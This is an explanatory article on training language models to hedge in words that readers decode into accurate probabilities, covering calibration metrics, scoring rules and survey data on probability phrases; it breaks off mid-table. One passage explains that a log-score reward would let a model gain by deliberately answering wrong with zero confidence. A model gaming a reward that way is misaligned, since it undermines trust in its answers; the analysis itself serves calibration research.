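# Training language models to use verbal hedges that readers decode correctly

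## What it takes for a hedge to be read correctly

Language models sometimes give wrong answers to questions about medicine, law, history and the news. A model can signal this risk with a hedge, a word or phrase that marks how sure the writer is, such as "probably", "I think" or "it is unlikely that". Linguists also call these phrases epistemic markers. Readers turn a hedge into a rough probability, often without noticing, and then either rely on the answer or check it.

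Training a model to hedge well means getting the rough probability its hedges convey to match how often it is right. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to attach a level of confidence to its answers to arithmetic problems. They knew of no earlier model that had expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. In one version, the model chose among five confidence words, and the researchers decided which fifth of the probability scale each word stood for. Meaningless labels worked slightly better than words like "lowest" and "medium", so a model can learn to express its confidence in terms that nobody outside the experiment could interpret. A hedge meant for readers must therefore be judged partly by how they interpret it.

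### The chain from confidence to inference

A model has some intrinsic confidence in a claim, meaning its own degree of belief, and then picks a phrase. The reader infers a probability from the wording, called the perceived probability. Each claim is true or false, and over many claims some share is true. Researchers have measured the gaps between intrinsic confidence, wording, perceived probability and the share of true claims under different names, and these gaps are easy to confuse with one another.

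A model is factually calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. The standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), is that 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Most work on the confidence of language models concerns the gap between confidence and accuracy, as *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes.

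Faithful calibration is agreement between the confidence that the model's words express and its intrinsic confidence. Words carry no number, so somebody has to supply one. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define the "decisiveness" of a claim as the probability that someone would give it on the evidence of the response alone. That is the perceived probability under another name. They then score a response by averaging over its claims:

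$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\,\text{decisiveness}(A_i) - \text{confidence}(A_i)\,|$$

A model's words can match its internal state perfectly and still mislead the reader, as when the model is sure of a false date and states it without a hedge. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call such cases "honest mistakes" in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*.

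Reader calibration, the goal of the training described here, compares the probability readers perceive with how often the claims are true, leaving out the steps in between.

Take an invented example. A model marks 100 answers "likely". Its intrinsic confidence in each is 80%, readers who see "likely" infer 65%, and 60 of the answers are right. The model is overconfident by 20 points. Readers under-read it by 15. The reader's error is the sum of the two, with their signs:

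$$\underbrace{(65 - 80)}_{\text{words against confidence}} + \underbrace{(80 - 60)}_{\text{confidence against truth}} = -15 + 20 = 5$$

Readers end up only 5 points too trusting because two errors happen to partly cancel each other out.

Correcting only the wording or only the overconfidence would improve its own metric but increase readers' error. Suppose an engineer notices that readers take the model's phrase to mean less than 80% confidence, and teaches it a stronger phrase that they do take to mean 80%. Faithful calibration is now perfect, but readers expect 80% of the answers to be right when only 60% are, so their error has grown from 5 points to 20. Suppose a different engineer leaves the wording habits alone and corrects the overconfidence, so that the model's confidence falls to 60%. The model then uses a weaker phrase, which readers again take 15 points too low, at 45%. Factual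 calibration is perfect, but readers now trust the answers 15 points too little.

The two errors won't reliably offset each other, because one can change without the other. On an easier subject, the same model might be right 75% of the time while still assigning 80% confidence and writing "likely", and the reader's error would go from 5 points too high to 10 points too low. Eliminating both errors guarantees a calibrated reader. Another option is to train directly on their sum. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) adopts a reader-based definition built on this idea.

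Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested 16 models on 10 datasets and found that leading methods for factual calibration mostly failed to make the models' wording more faithful to their confidence, and could make it less so. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found that the average confidence behind a given hedge shifts from task to task, which makes it hard for a reader to learn what a particular model means by it.

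### Estimating confidence by asking again

Nobody can directly measure how strongly a model believes a claim. The probabilities that the model assigns to its own words mix uncertainty about the claim with uncertainty about phrasing. Lin and colleagues point out that when a claim can be paraphrased in many ways, the model may assign each paraphrase a low probability, however sure it is of the claim.

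The usual substitute is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree. Yona and colleagues sample 20 answers in addition to the one being tested and use a judge model to decide which of them contradict it. Confidence is the share that do not. If a model gives 1961 as a politician's birth year and 4 of the 20 additional answers give another year, its confidence is 0.8. An estimate of 0.8 from 20 samples has a standard error of about 9 points, so the method can sort answers into broad bands but cannot distinguish 75% from 80% on a single question.

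Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use a closely related method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample ten answers and group together those that imply each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. Then they compute the entropy over the groups, which measures how spread out the answers are. Researchers judge such a signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, entropy over meanings scored 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed from the exact wording.

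The main weakness of the entropy method is that it can miss errors a model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues say that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated those cases by collecting wrong answers that a model repeated, in substance, in all of 15 further samples. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the entropy method separated ordinary errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.88. On the repeated errors, its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Across nine models of different sizes, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose a little.

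Reasoning, where a model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, seems to make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. When the 8-billion-parameter model was given a set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten such comparisons. Reasoning also made errors rarer, which offsets some of the harm. But when a reasoning model does give a wrong answer, checking whether its samples agree is less likely to reveal the error.

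A repeated error is a false claim with confidence near 100%, so wording that is perfectly faithful to that confidence will not include a hedge. Catching the error takes information from outside the model's own samples, such as the correct answers to training questions or the answers of a second model. Using a second model has some promise because repeated errors are often peculiar to one model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made repeated errors.

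*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that sampling gave the most robust confidence signal of those tested, but required significant compute for every answer. Sampling therefore makes more sense for labeling training data or evaluating a finished model than for running each time a user asks a question.

### Calibration error, and why it is not enough

The standard summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo and colleagues sort predictions into groups of similar probability and average the gaps:

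$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is one group, $n$ the total number of answers, acc the share of the group that is right, and conf its average probability. For factual calibration, that probability is the model's confidence. For reader calibration it is the perceived probability. Suppose a model gives 200 answers with three hedges (the numbers are again invented):

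| Hedge | Answers | Readers infer | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "almost certainly" | 60 | 95% | 51 (85%) | 10 points |
| "likely" | 100 | 65% | 60 (60%) | 5 points |
| "possibly" | 40 | 40% | 19 (47.5%) | 7.5 points |

The ECE is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.07, so readers are off by 7 percentage points on average.

If the model instead puts "likely" in front of all 200 answers, readers infer 65% every time. Since 130 of the 200 answers are right, which is also 65%, the ECE drops to zero, the best possible score. But readers can no longer tell a solid answer from a shaky one. The hedges have lost discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The AUROC of the readers' probabilities falls from about 0.66 with the three hedges to 0.5 with the single hedge.

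A weather forecast that repeats the historical record for the date is calibrated by construction. But Gneiting and Raftery (2005) observe in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such a forecast often lacks sharpness, meaning that it spreads its probability too widely to be of much use. They want forecasts to be as sharp as calibration allows. A smaller version of this problem can occur among answers that share a hedge. If "likely" answers are right 80% of the time in geography and 40% in chemistry, an even mix is right 60% of the time, and ECE reflects only that average.

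Yona and colleagues collected published AUROC values, which measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To reduce its errors to 5% by refusing doubtful questions, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. This is a good argument for hedging doubtful answers instead of withholding them. But a weak confidence signal also limits what training in wording can do, because a hedge based on that signal will not sort answers any better than the signal does.

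### Scores that favour the true probability

A scoring rule grades one stated probability against what turned out to be the case. Gneiting and Raftery call a rule proper if a forecaster's expected score is best when the forecaster states the probability they actually believe, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. Write $q$ for the stated probability and $a$ for the outcome, 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The two most common rules, with lower scores better, are:

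$$\text{Brier: } (q-a)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log: } -a\log q-(1-a)\log(1-q)$$

If the claim is true with probability $p$ and the forecaster states probability $q$, the expected Brier score is $p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$, which equals $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when $q=p$. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) also gets $q=p$ for the log score by setting the derivative of the expected score to zero.

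Many sensible-looking rules fail this test. One is the plain distance $|q-a|$. If a claim has a 60% chance of being true, the expected distance is $0.6(1-q)+0.4q = 0.6-0.2q$, which is smallest at $q=1$, so a forecaster graded this way does best by claiming certainty.

Proper scoring rules also penalize using the same hedge for every answer. On the 200 answers above, the readers' probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.214 with three hedges and 0.228 when every answer uses "likely". Lower is better, so the three hedges score better on this measure, although their ECE is worse.

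This makes proper scoring rules useful as training targets. Supervised finetuning trains a model further to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses and shifts the model toward the one marked as better in each pair. A scoring rule fits most directly into reinforcement learning, as the reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) lists several recent systems that use Brier or log scores this way.

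The log score and the Brier score are both proper, but the choice between them still matters. The log score gives an infinite penalty for an error made with full confidence, so *Rewarding Doubt* clips it near 0 and 1, and the reward no longer distinguishes between confidences inside the clipped ranges. The log score causes another problem when the model also chooses the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. A calibrated model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then earns $p-p(1-p)=p^2$ on average, so it does best with the answer most likely to be right. With the log score instead, a coin-flip answer earns about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer labelled 0% confident earns zero, so the model would gain by being wrong on purpose.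 With the Brier version, ECE on a set of multi-step questions was 0.03, against 0.37 after training for correctness alone, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). Those confidences were numbers, whereas a verbal hedge can be scored only after a reader has interpreted it.

### Two uses of "likely"

"The treaty was likely signed in 1648" and "It will likely rain tomorrow" use "likely" for different kinds of uncertainty. The treaty already has a date, so the doubt lies entirely with the writer, and looking the date up would remove it. Similarly, Damani and colleagues note that once a model has given an answer, the objective probability that it is correct is 0 or 1, and any probability in between describes the limits of the predictor. By contrast, a forecaster with excellent data may still have to say there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer,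 Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard division between model uncertainty, which more training data can usually reduce, and data uncertainty, which comes from randomness, noise or ambiguity that nobody can resolve.

The word "likely" can express a model's doubt about its own memory or the chance of an event in the world. A proper scoring rule treats both alike once the outcome is known, but repeated sampling does not. If a model answers "rain is likely" in all 20 samples, repeated sampling gives it a confidence near 100%, even though the probability of rain is perhaps 70%, so a sensible forecast looks like needless hedging. Yona and colleagues avoided a related problem by excluding ambiguous questions, so that each remaining question had a single correct answer. Readers also need to know which meaning is intended, because they can check an answer the model is unsure it remembers,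 whereas a real chance of rain is a reason to bring an umbrella.

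## What probabilities readers attach to common words

Intelligence analysts have long dealt with misread hedges. They call words that state how likely an event is "words of estimative probability", after an article by Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes a US intelligence estimate from March 1951 that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

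A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording. One had been thinking of 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between. Kent wondered whether the board had also agreed on the wording of the 28 previous estimates without agreeing on the probabilities.

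### Kent's table and the poets

Kent and a colleague on the board, the lawyer Max Foster, set out to fix the vocabulary. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but soon gave this up. The evidence behind an estimate was rarely good enough to justify such fine distinctions, and readers could not have recovered them from the words anyway. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and kept five grades between impossibility and certainty:

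| Kent's phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Each grade had synonyms, such as "likely" and "we believe" for "probable", and "unlikely" and "we doubt" for "probably not". The scheme had minor flaws. For example, no phrase covered 15%, and a note to readers put "unlikely" at about one chance in four, although its grade was centred on 30%.

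Kent also considered writers who combine two hedges, as in "we believe it is likely". If each phrase means 75% and both count, the combined probability is about 56%. Kent thought that writers almost never mean this, and that they add "we believe" out of modesty and use only "likely" to state the probability.

Kent called the opponents of the table "poets" and its supporters "mathematicians". One poet accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a false precision. The poets also valued phrases like "may well", which give a rough sense of the odds where the evidence would not support "probably". Kent regarded this as fudging. He accepted, but deplored, their argument that poets are probably as common among readers as among writers, and that such readers will miss the meaning of a carefully chosen word. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary. A later CIA introduction to his article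 says the effort to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

### What surveys found

The dispute depends partly on whether readers already attach roughly the same number to each word, which a survey can test. Wark (1964), in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers about 41 expressions. For each one, respondents chose a number of chances in 100, in steps of 10 from 0 to 100, or marked "not applicable" if they thought no number fit. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of respondents were within 10 points of the most common answer.

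Sixteen expressions passed. Among analysts, 90% gave "probably" a number within 10 points of 75, and 83% gave "likely" a number within 10 points of 70. "Serious possibility" failed, as only 49% of analysts were close to the most common answer and their answers had two peaks. Policy officers, who read the estimates, tended to give lower numbers than the analysts who wrote them. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 80 among policy officers and 90 among analysts. Only one of the 303 respondents rejected numbers for every expression, though Wark suspected that many people who opposed assigning numbers had not replied.

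In a smaller but better-known survey, about two dozen NATO military officers, who were used to reading intelligence reports, assigned numbers to the probability phrases in a set of sentences. Their numbers for the same phrases differed considerably. The sample is large enough to show that experienced readers disagree, but too small to establish a reliable value for any word. *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018) credits the survey to Kent, but it comes from a 1977 handbook by Barclay and colleagues.

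Averages over larger groups are steadier. In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) collected the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies. Participants were mostly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, even though the questions, instructions and context differed. They also reviewed evidence that the expressions' meanings had held steady over 20 years and changed only mildly in translation.

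A much larger dataset comes from an online quiz run by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in which people gave a number from 0 to 100 for each of 19 phrases, shown in random order and without any surrounding sentence. Kucharski (2026) published the answers in *CAPphrase*, and Thimons (2026) used them in *Tidy Tuesday* to calculate summary figures for all 5,174 respondents. The table below shows twelve of the phrases. The last column leaves out the lowest and highest tenth of answers.

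| Phrase | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 1–10 |
| Highly unlikely | 5 | 9.2 | 12.4 | 1–20 |
| Unlikely | 20 | 19.0 | 11.3 | 5–30 |
| Might happen | 40 | 40.0 | 17.7 | 15–60 |
| About even | 50 | 50.0 | 3.7 | 50–50 |
| Better than even | 60 | 58.1 | 6.8 | 51–65 |
| Realistic possibility | 60 | 57.0 | 20.5 | 25–80 |
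| Probable | 75 | 71.4 | 12.0 | 60–85 |
| Likely | 75 | 72.6 | 10.3 | 60–85 |
| Very good chance | 80 | 79.2 | 9.9 | 70–90 |
| Highly likely | 90 | 85.3 | 10.9 | 75–95 |
| Almost certain | 95 | 94.0 | 5.8 | 90–99 |

The respondents chose to take part. Most were native English speakers, and the sample leaned toward highly educated people and people in Britain and the United States. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports that more than half of the answers were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5, so a difference of a few points between two medians means little.

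Even so, the values agree well with older ones. The most common answer for "likely" among Wark's analysts was 70. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, surveyed 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia. Respondents' average answer for "likely" was 73 in a sentence from an intelligence report and 75 for the word alone. "Likely" and "probable" are also nearly interchangeable. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that expressions built on the two words were numerically synonymous.

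Mosteller and Youtz proposed that adding a word such as "very" halves a phrase's distance from the nearer end of the scale. This rule fits the 2026 answers if "highly" works like "very". "Likely" averages 72.6, so the rule predicts 86.3 for "highly likely", and the actual average is 85.3. For "highly unlikely", the rule predicts 9.5, and the actual average is 9.2. Other modifiers are less predictable. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, found no systematic effect for "rather".

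Negative words such as "unlikely" need their own measurements, because subtracting the average for "likely" from 100 gives too high a value for "unlikely". The two averages add up to only 85 in the figures from Mosteller and Youtz, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), and to about 92 in the 2026 quiz.

Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople understand health information and judged their interpretations of probability words "extremely variable". For "probable", the averages from different studies all fell between 66% and 74%, but individual answers, which only a few studies reported, ranged from 20% to 100%. This variability among individuals is compatible with Mosteller and Youtz's conclusion about averages. Such averages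 are a reasonable start for a hedge lexicon, a table that pairs each hedge with the probabilities readers infer from it, but they are a poor guide to how a particular reader will interpret a hedge.

### A word's meaning as a curve

Asking each person for one number also hides how well the word fits other probabilities. A reader who answers 75% for "likely" would probably accept the word for a 70% chance and object to it for a 40% chance. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, represented this with a membership function, a curve that shows how well a word fits each probability. Its value is 0 for probabilities that the word does not describe at all, 1 for those it definitely describes, and in between for borderline cases.

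Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox measured such curves without using numbers. They showed 20 graduate students a phrase above a spinner divided into red and yellow sectors. The students moved an arrow along a line to show how well the phrase described the chance of landing on yellow. Each phrase appeared with six different spinners, which gave six points on its curve. In a second task, the students saw two spinners at a time and moved the arrow toward the one the phrase described better. The two methods gave curves of similar shape, but the first made the phrases look vaguer, and the researchers thought the second might be more accurate where the two differed.

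Wintle and colleagues used a quicker method. They asked people for the lowest, best and highest probability that a phrase could mean, and drew a triangle through the three answers. If these are $a$, $b$ and $c$, the curve is:

$$\mu(p) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p-a}{b-a} & a \le p \le b \\[2mm] \dfrac{c-p}{c-b} & b < p \le c \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Someone who gives 60%, 75% and 90% for "likely" has a curve that peaks at 75% and has a value of 0.67 at 70%. The 0.67 means that the word fits a 70% chance fairly well. It is not a probability, and the values along a curve need not add up to 1. To score a hedge as a forecast, a researcher still has to turn the curve into a single probability, for example by taking its peak.

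Wintle and colleagues averaged the triangles for each phrase and set the boundary between neighbouring phrases where their average curves crossed. But Rapoport and colleagues consider it meaningless to average curves from different people. If one reader uses "probable" only for chances of 60% to 70%, and another only for 80% to 90%, the average curve is wide, as if the word were vague, although both readers have a precise meaning in mind. An average curve can still help place a boundary for a whole population, but its width is a poor measure of how vague the word is to any one reader.

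### Differences between people and within one person

The spread in a survey comes more from differences between people than from shifts in each person's reading from one day to the next. This holds whether researchers measure readings with single numbers, ranges or curves. Rapoport and colleagues tested the same students in two sessions, usually a day or two apart. Each student's curves were stable, but curves for the same phrase differed substantially from student to student. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) cites several literature reviews that reached the same conclusion. For example, one person may regularly take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50%, and another at least 75%.

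The evidence that each person interprets these phrases consistently is limited, because the students made their judgments only a day or two apart and judged every phrase in the same setting. Some other studies have disputed how consistent people are, because the same person can interpret a word differently in another context.

Disagreement between readers has a cost, which the Brier score can measure. Suppose that claims carrying some hedge are true with probability $p$. Readers infer various probabilities from the hedge, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Their average Brier score is then:

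$$\underbrace{(m-p)^2}_{\text{error of the average reader}} + \underbrace{s^2}_{\text{disagreement between readers}} + \; p(1-p)$$

Training can shrink the first term by changing which claims get the hedge, but it can change the second only by changing the wording, because that term depends on how people read the phrase. With the 2026 figures, disagreement among readers adds about 0.001 for "about even", 0.011 for "likely" and 0.042 for "realistic possibility". An error of 0.042 is about as large as if every reader were off by 20 points in the same direction. A model could use "realistic possibility" for exactly the right claims and still leave most of its readers with a poor estimate.

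It is less clear whether negative words cause more disagreement. Wintle and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". In the 2026 quiz, the standard deviations differed by only one point, and the middle 80% of answers covered 25 points for both words. Misreading may explain part of the difference. Kucharski removes extreme answers from the published analysis because some people misread words, for example taking "highly unlikely" for "highly likely". A few such mistakes can raise a standard deviation a lot. Real users make them too, so a test of a trained model should count them separately if it discards them.

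### Why "possible" is the hard case

Mosteller and Youtz found stable averages, but "possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people. Kent had already described two of these meanings. The word can mean only that something is neither certain nor impossible. Kent wanted to reserve it for this sense, to signal that a matter was important but that nobody could put odds on it. In everyday speech, it often means a low probability, which Kent put at anywhere below 40, 30 or 20 percent.

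Later data fit this account. Petridis and colleagues describe human readings of "possible" as split between values near zero and values near 50%. In Wark's survey, the most common answer for "possibly" was 50, but only 53% of analysts came within 10 points of it, and answers ran from about 10 to 80. Some of the answers at 50 may have meant "it could be anything" rather than an even chance, because when a respondent marked a range, Wark recorded its midpoint. Wark notes that Kent's own range for "possible", 10 to 90, would have been recorded as 50.

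Andreadis and colleagues report an average of 43% for "possible" from six health studies, and Ulmer and colleagues cite an average of 42%, with a range from 17% to 89%, from research on how people use and interpret the word. But when readers fall into two groups, the average can be a number that nobody has in mind. If half of readers infer 10% and the other half 50%, the average is 30%. A model that writes "possible" on claims that are true 30% of the time would have a calibration error of zero by that average, even though every reader would be off by 20 points. Language models also interpret the word differently from people. The 19 models that Petridis and colleagues tested gave it a probability of about 51% on average, compared with a human figure of about 37%.

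Adding an adjective doesn't solve the problem. Kent's first rule was not to modify "possible", which ruled out phrases like "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". "Realistic possibility" has the widest spread of all 19 phrases in the 2026 quiz. British intelligence guidance defines it as a 40% to 50% chance, as Kucharski notes, but the median answer was 60%.

"Could", "may" and "might", which Kent listed as synonyms for "possible", do little better. In the quiz, "could happen", "may happen" and "might happen" all had a median of 40 and standard deviations of 17 to 18 points. When Kucharski asked whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable, people split almost evenly. "May" narrowly passed Wark's test in 1964, with 73% of analysts within 10 points of 50, so the public doesn't necessarily share a consensus among analysts.

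### How many levels words can carry

Kent settled on five grades by judgment, and the 2026 figures allow a rough check. Show "likely" to one randomly chosen reader and "almost certain" to another. If answers follow a bell curve with the means and standard deviations in the table, the second reader will give the higher number about 96% of the time. Real answers are rounded and lopsided, so such figures are approximate. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

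| Weaker phrase | Stronger phrase | Stronger phrase gets the higher number |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Unlikely | 88% |
| Unlikely | About even | over 99% |
| About even | Likely | 98% |
| Likely | Almost certain | 96% |
| Highly unlikely | Unlikely | 72% |
| Likely | Highly likely | 80% |
| Highly likely | Almost certain | 76% |

The first four rows form a scale of five levels that different readers will nearly always put in the right order. "Better than even" could be a sixth, since it ranks above "about even" 85% of the time and below "likely" 88% of the time. Adding "highly likely" and "highly unlikely" produces much more overlap. Wintle and colleagues found boundaries between all seven phrases of an American intelligence scale, but the curves for two phrases can cross at a clear point and still overlap heavily. The extra phrases may be more useful within a single answer, where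 one reader can compare "likely" with "highly likely".

Five or six levels do not cover the scale evenly, and no stable phrase falls between about 20% and 50%. Kent meant "probably not" to stand for 30%, but the most common answer in Wark's survey was 20%. Kent noted that a 30% chance of something important deserves attention, yet "improbable" makes it sound negligible. A model that is 35% sure of a claim therefore has to use a longer phrase or a number. Words are also too imprecise for very small chances. Andreadis and colleagues found that laypeople take "rare" to mean about 10% on average, while European drug labels use it for risks of 0.01% to 0.1%.

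Training should leave out "possible" and "possibly", "possibility" with any adjective, and "could", "may" and "might" as signals of a particular probability. Verbs of opinion and appearance are also doubtful. In Wark's survey, "believe", "suggests" and "apparently" all fell short of the consensus threshold, and at least a fifth of respondents refused to give a number for "seems". Neither Wark's list nor Kucharski's included "I think". For the closest word, "believe", only 55% of analysts gave a number within 10 points of 70 when it stood alone, but agreement around 80 reached 76% for "we believe" in a full sentence about something that would not happen. Before training a model to use "I think" as a signal, a developer would have to measure how readers interpret it in the kinds of sentences the model writes.

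## How wording and context change what a hedge conveys

The surveys used to build a hedge lexicon show people a word alone, or in a sentence or two chosen for the test. A model's readers see the same word in a sentence about a rash, a tax deadline or a football result, and they already have some idea how common such things are and how much they matter. In experiments, both the wording and the subject can change the probability readers infer or what they do with it.

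### Kinds of hedge

Only some kinds of English hedge indicate how probable a claim is. Adverbs, adjectives and nouns do this most directly, as in "probably", "it is likely that" and "a good chance".

Modal verbs such as "may", "might" and "must" mostly mark that a question is open or that the writer has inferred the answer. Someone who can see the keys would write "The keys are in the car", so "The keys must be in the car" signals an inference, even though it sounds strong. "Can" is vaguer still, because it fits any degree of risk. Teigen's talk *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* (2025) describes a study in which people explaining why something is risky mentioned probability or frequency in no more than about 15% of cases. They favoured the word "can", as in "you can fall and be killed".

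Attitude verbs such as "I think" and "I doubt" report the writer's state of mind. They are ambiguous because they can also express taste, as in "I think the film is too long", which gives the reader no probability to infer. With "not", "I don't think it rained" usually means "I think it didn't rain", which is a stronger claim than merely lacking the belief that it rained. Evidentials such as "it seems", "apparently" and "reportedly" indicate where the information came from and leave the reader to judge how good the source is.

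A sentence with no hedge also conveys a probability. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) assumes that a speaker may state something without a hedge once its probability passes a threshold somewhat below 1, since people assert things they consider very likely but not certain. Adding "certain" doesn't reliably move the reader closer to 100%. Teigen reports that people found a plain statement, such as "Jack has two cars", more believable than the same statement with a claim of certainty added. Mentioning certainty may suggest that someone has doubted the claim. It can also turn an exact number into a minimum, because a person who is certain that Jack has two cars might not rule out a third. A model that adds "certainly" to its best answers could therefore make them less convincing.

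Writers often combine hedges. "It may possibly rain" expresses a single doubt twice, like Kent's "we believe it is likely", while "it seems likely" gives a source and a probability. When two hedges cover two independent claims, readers should multiply the probabilities. If a bridge was "probably" built in 1890 and "probably" built by a local firm, and each claim has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 49%. Teigen notes that people may mistakenly judge the combination of two "likely" events to be more probable than one of them alone. An evaluation that scores a whole sentence with one number would not detect this mistake.

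### Base rates

The base rate of an event is how often events of that kind happen in general. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) ran two experiments on how base rates affect what people take these expressions to mean. In the first, professional weather forecasters interpreted statements about medical situations. In the second, students read pairs of similar forecasts that differed only in how probable a separate group had judged the events to be. Interpretations of neutral words like "possible" and high-probability words like "usually" rose steeply with the base rate, while those of low-probability words like "rarely" changed much less. The students' answers seemed to be some kind of average of the word's meaning and the base rate.

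Suppose a reader takes "likely" to mean 75% on its own, and gives equal weight to that figure and the event's base rate. If the base rate is 70%, the reader infers about 73%. If it is 10%, the reader infers about 43% from the same word. If the model's 75% already accounted for how rare the event is, the reader has counted the base rate twice. A model could therefore use "likely" exactly as the lexicon prescribes and still leave readers too doubtful about surprising facts, where a well-founded answer is most useful to them.

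Numbers reduce this problem but may not remove it. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes an experiment in which people put a numeric risk of catching malaria on a trip into words. Those told the trip was to Honolulu chose terms such as "quite unlikely", and those told it was to Calcutta later remembered a higher number. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, Windschitl and Weber gave people experts' numeric forecasts and found that context still changed how certain they felt that the event would happen. Part of this effect came from how typical the event seemed in its setting, independently of the base rate people had in mind.

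### Severity and tact

Weber and Hilton asked people what probability their doctor had in mind when using the same phrase, such as "slight chance", about warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), they attributed the differences in people's answers partly to base rates and partly to severity, with more severe outcomes leading to higher estimates. Strong effects remained that neither factor explained. *Lost in Translation?*, a paper on climate reports in different languages, reports that Harris and Corner (2011) also found that people read higher probabilities into phrases about very negative outcomes than about more neutral ones.

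Weber and Hilton suggested that a severe outcome draws a worried reader's attention to higher probabilities. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, proposed that readers instead suspect the speaker of softening bad news. In "your bad breath is possibly the reason people shun you", "possibly" is polite, and the listener infers that the speaker is fairly sure. They cite a count of American English speech in which 39% of probability terms served to spare someone's feelings or dignity.

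Researchers asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness soon, and then the same for insomnia. The two conditions were about equally common in France, so base rates should not have affected the comparison. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They then said whether the doctor was unsure or was trying to break the news tactfully.

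| | Heard as tact | Best-fitting probability, overall | Among those who heard doubt | Among those who heard tact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 17% | 59% | 57% | 71% |
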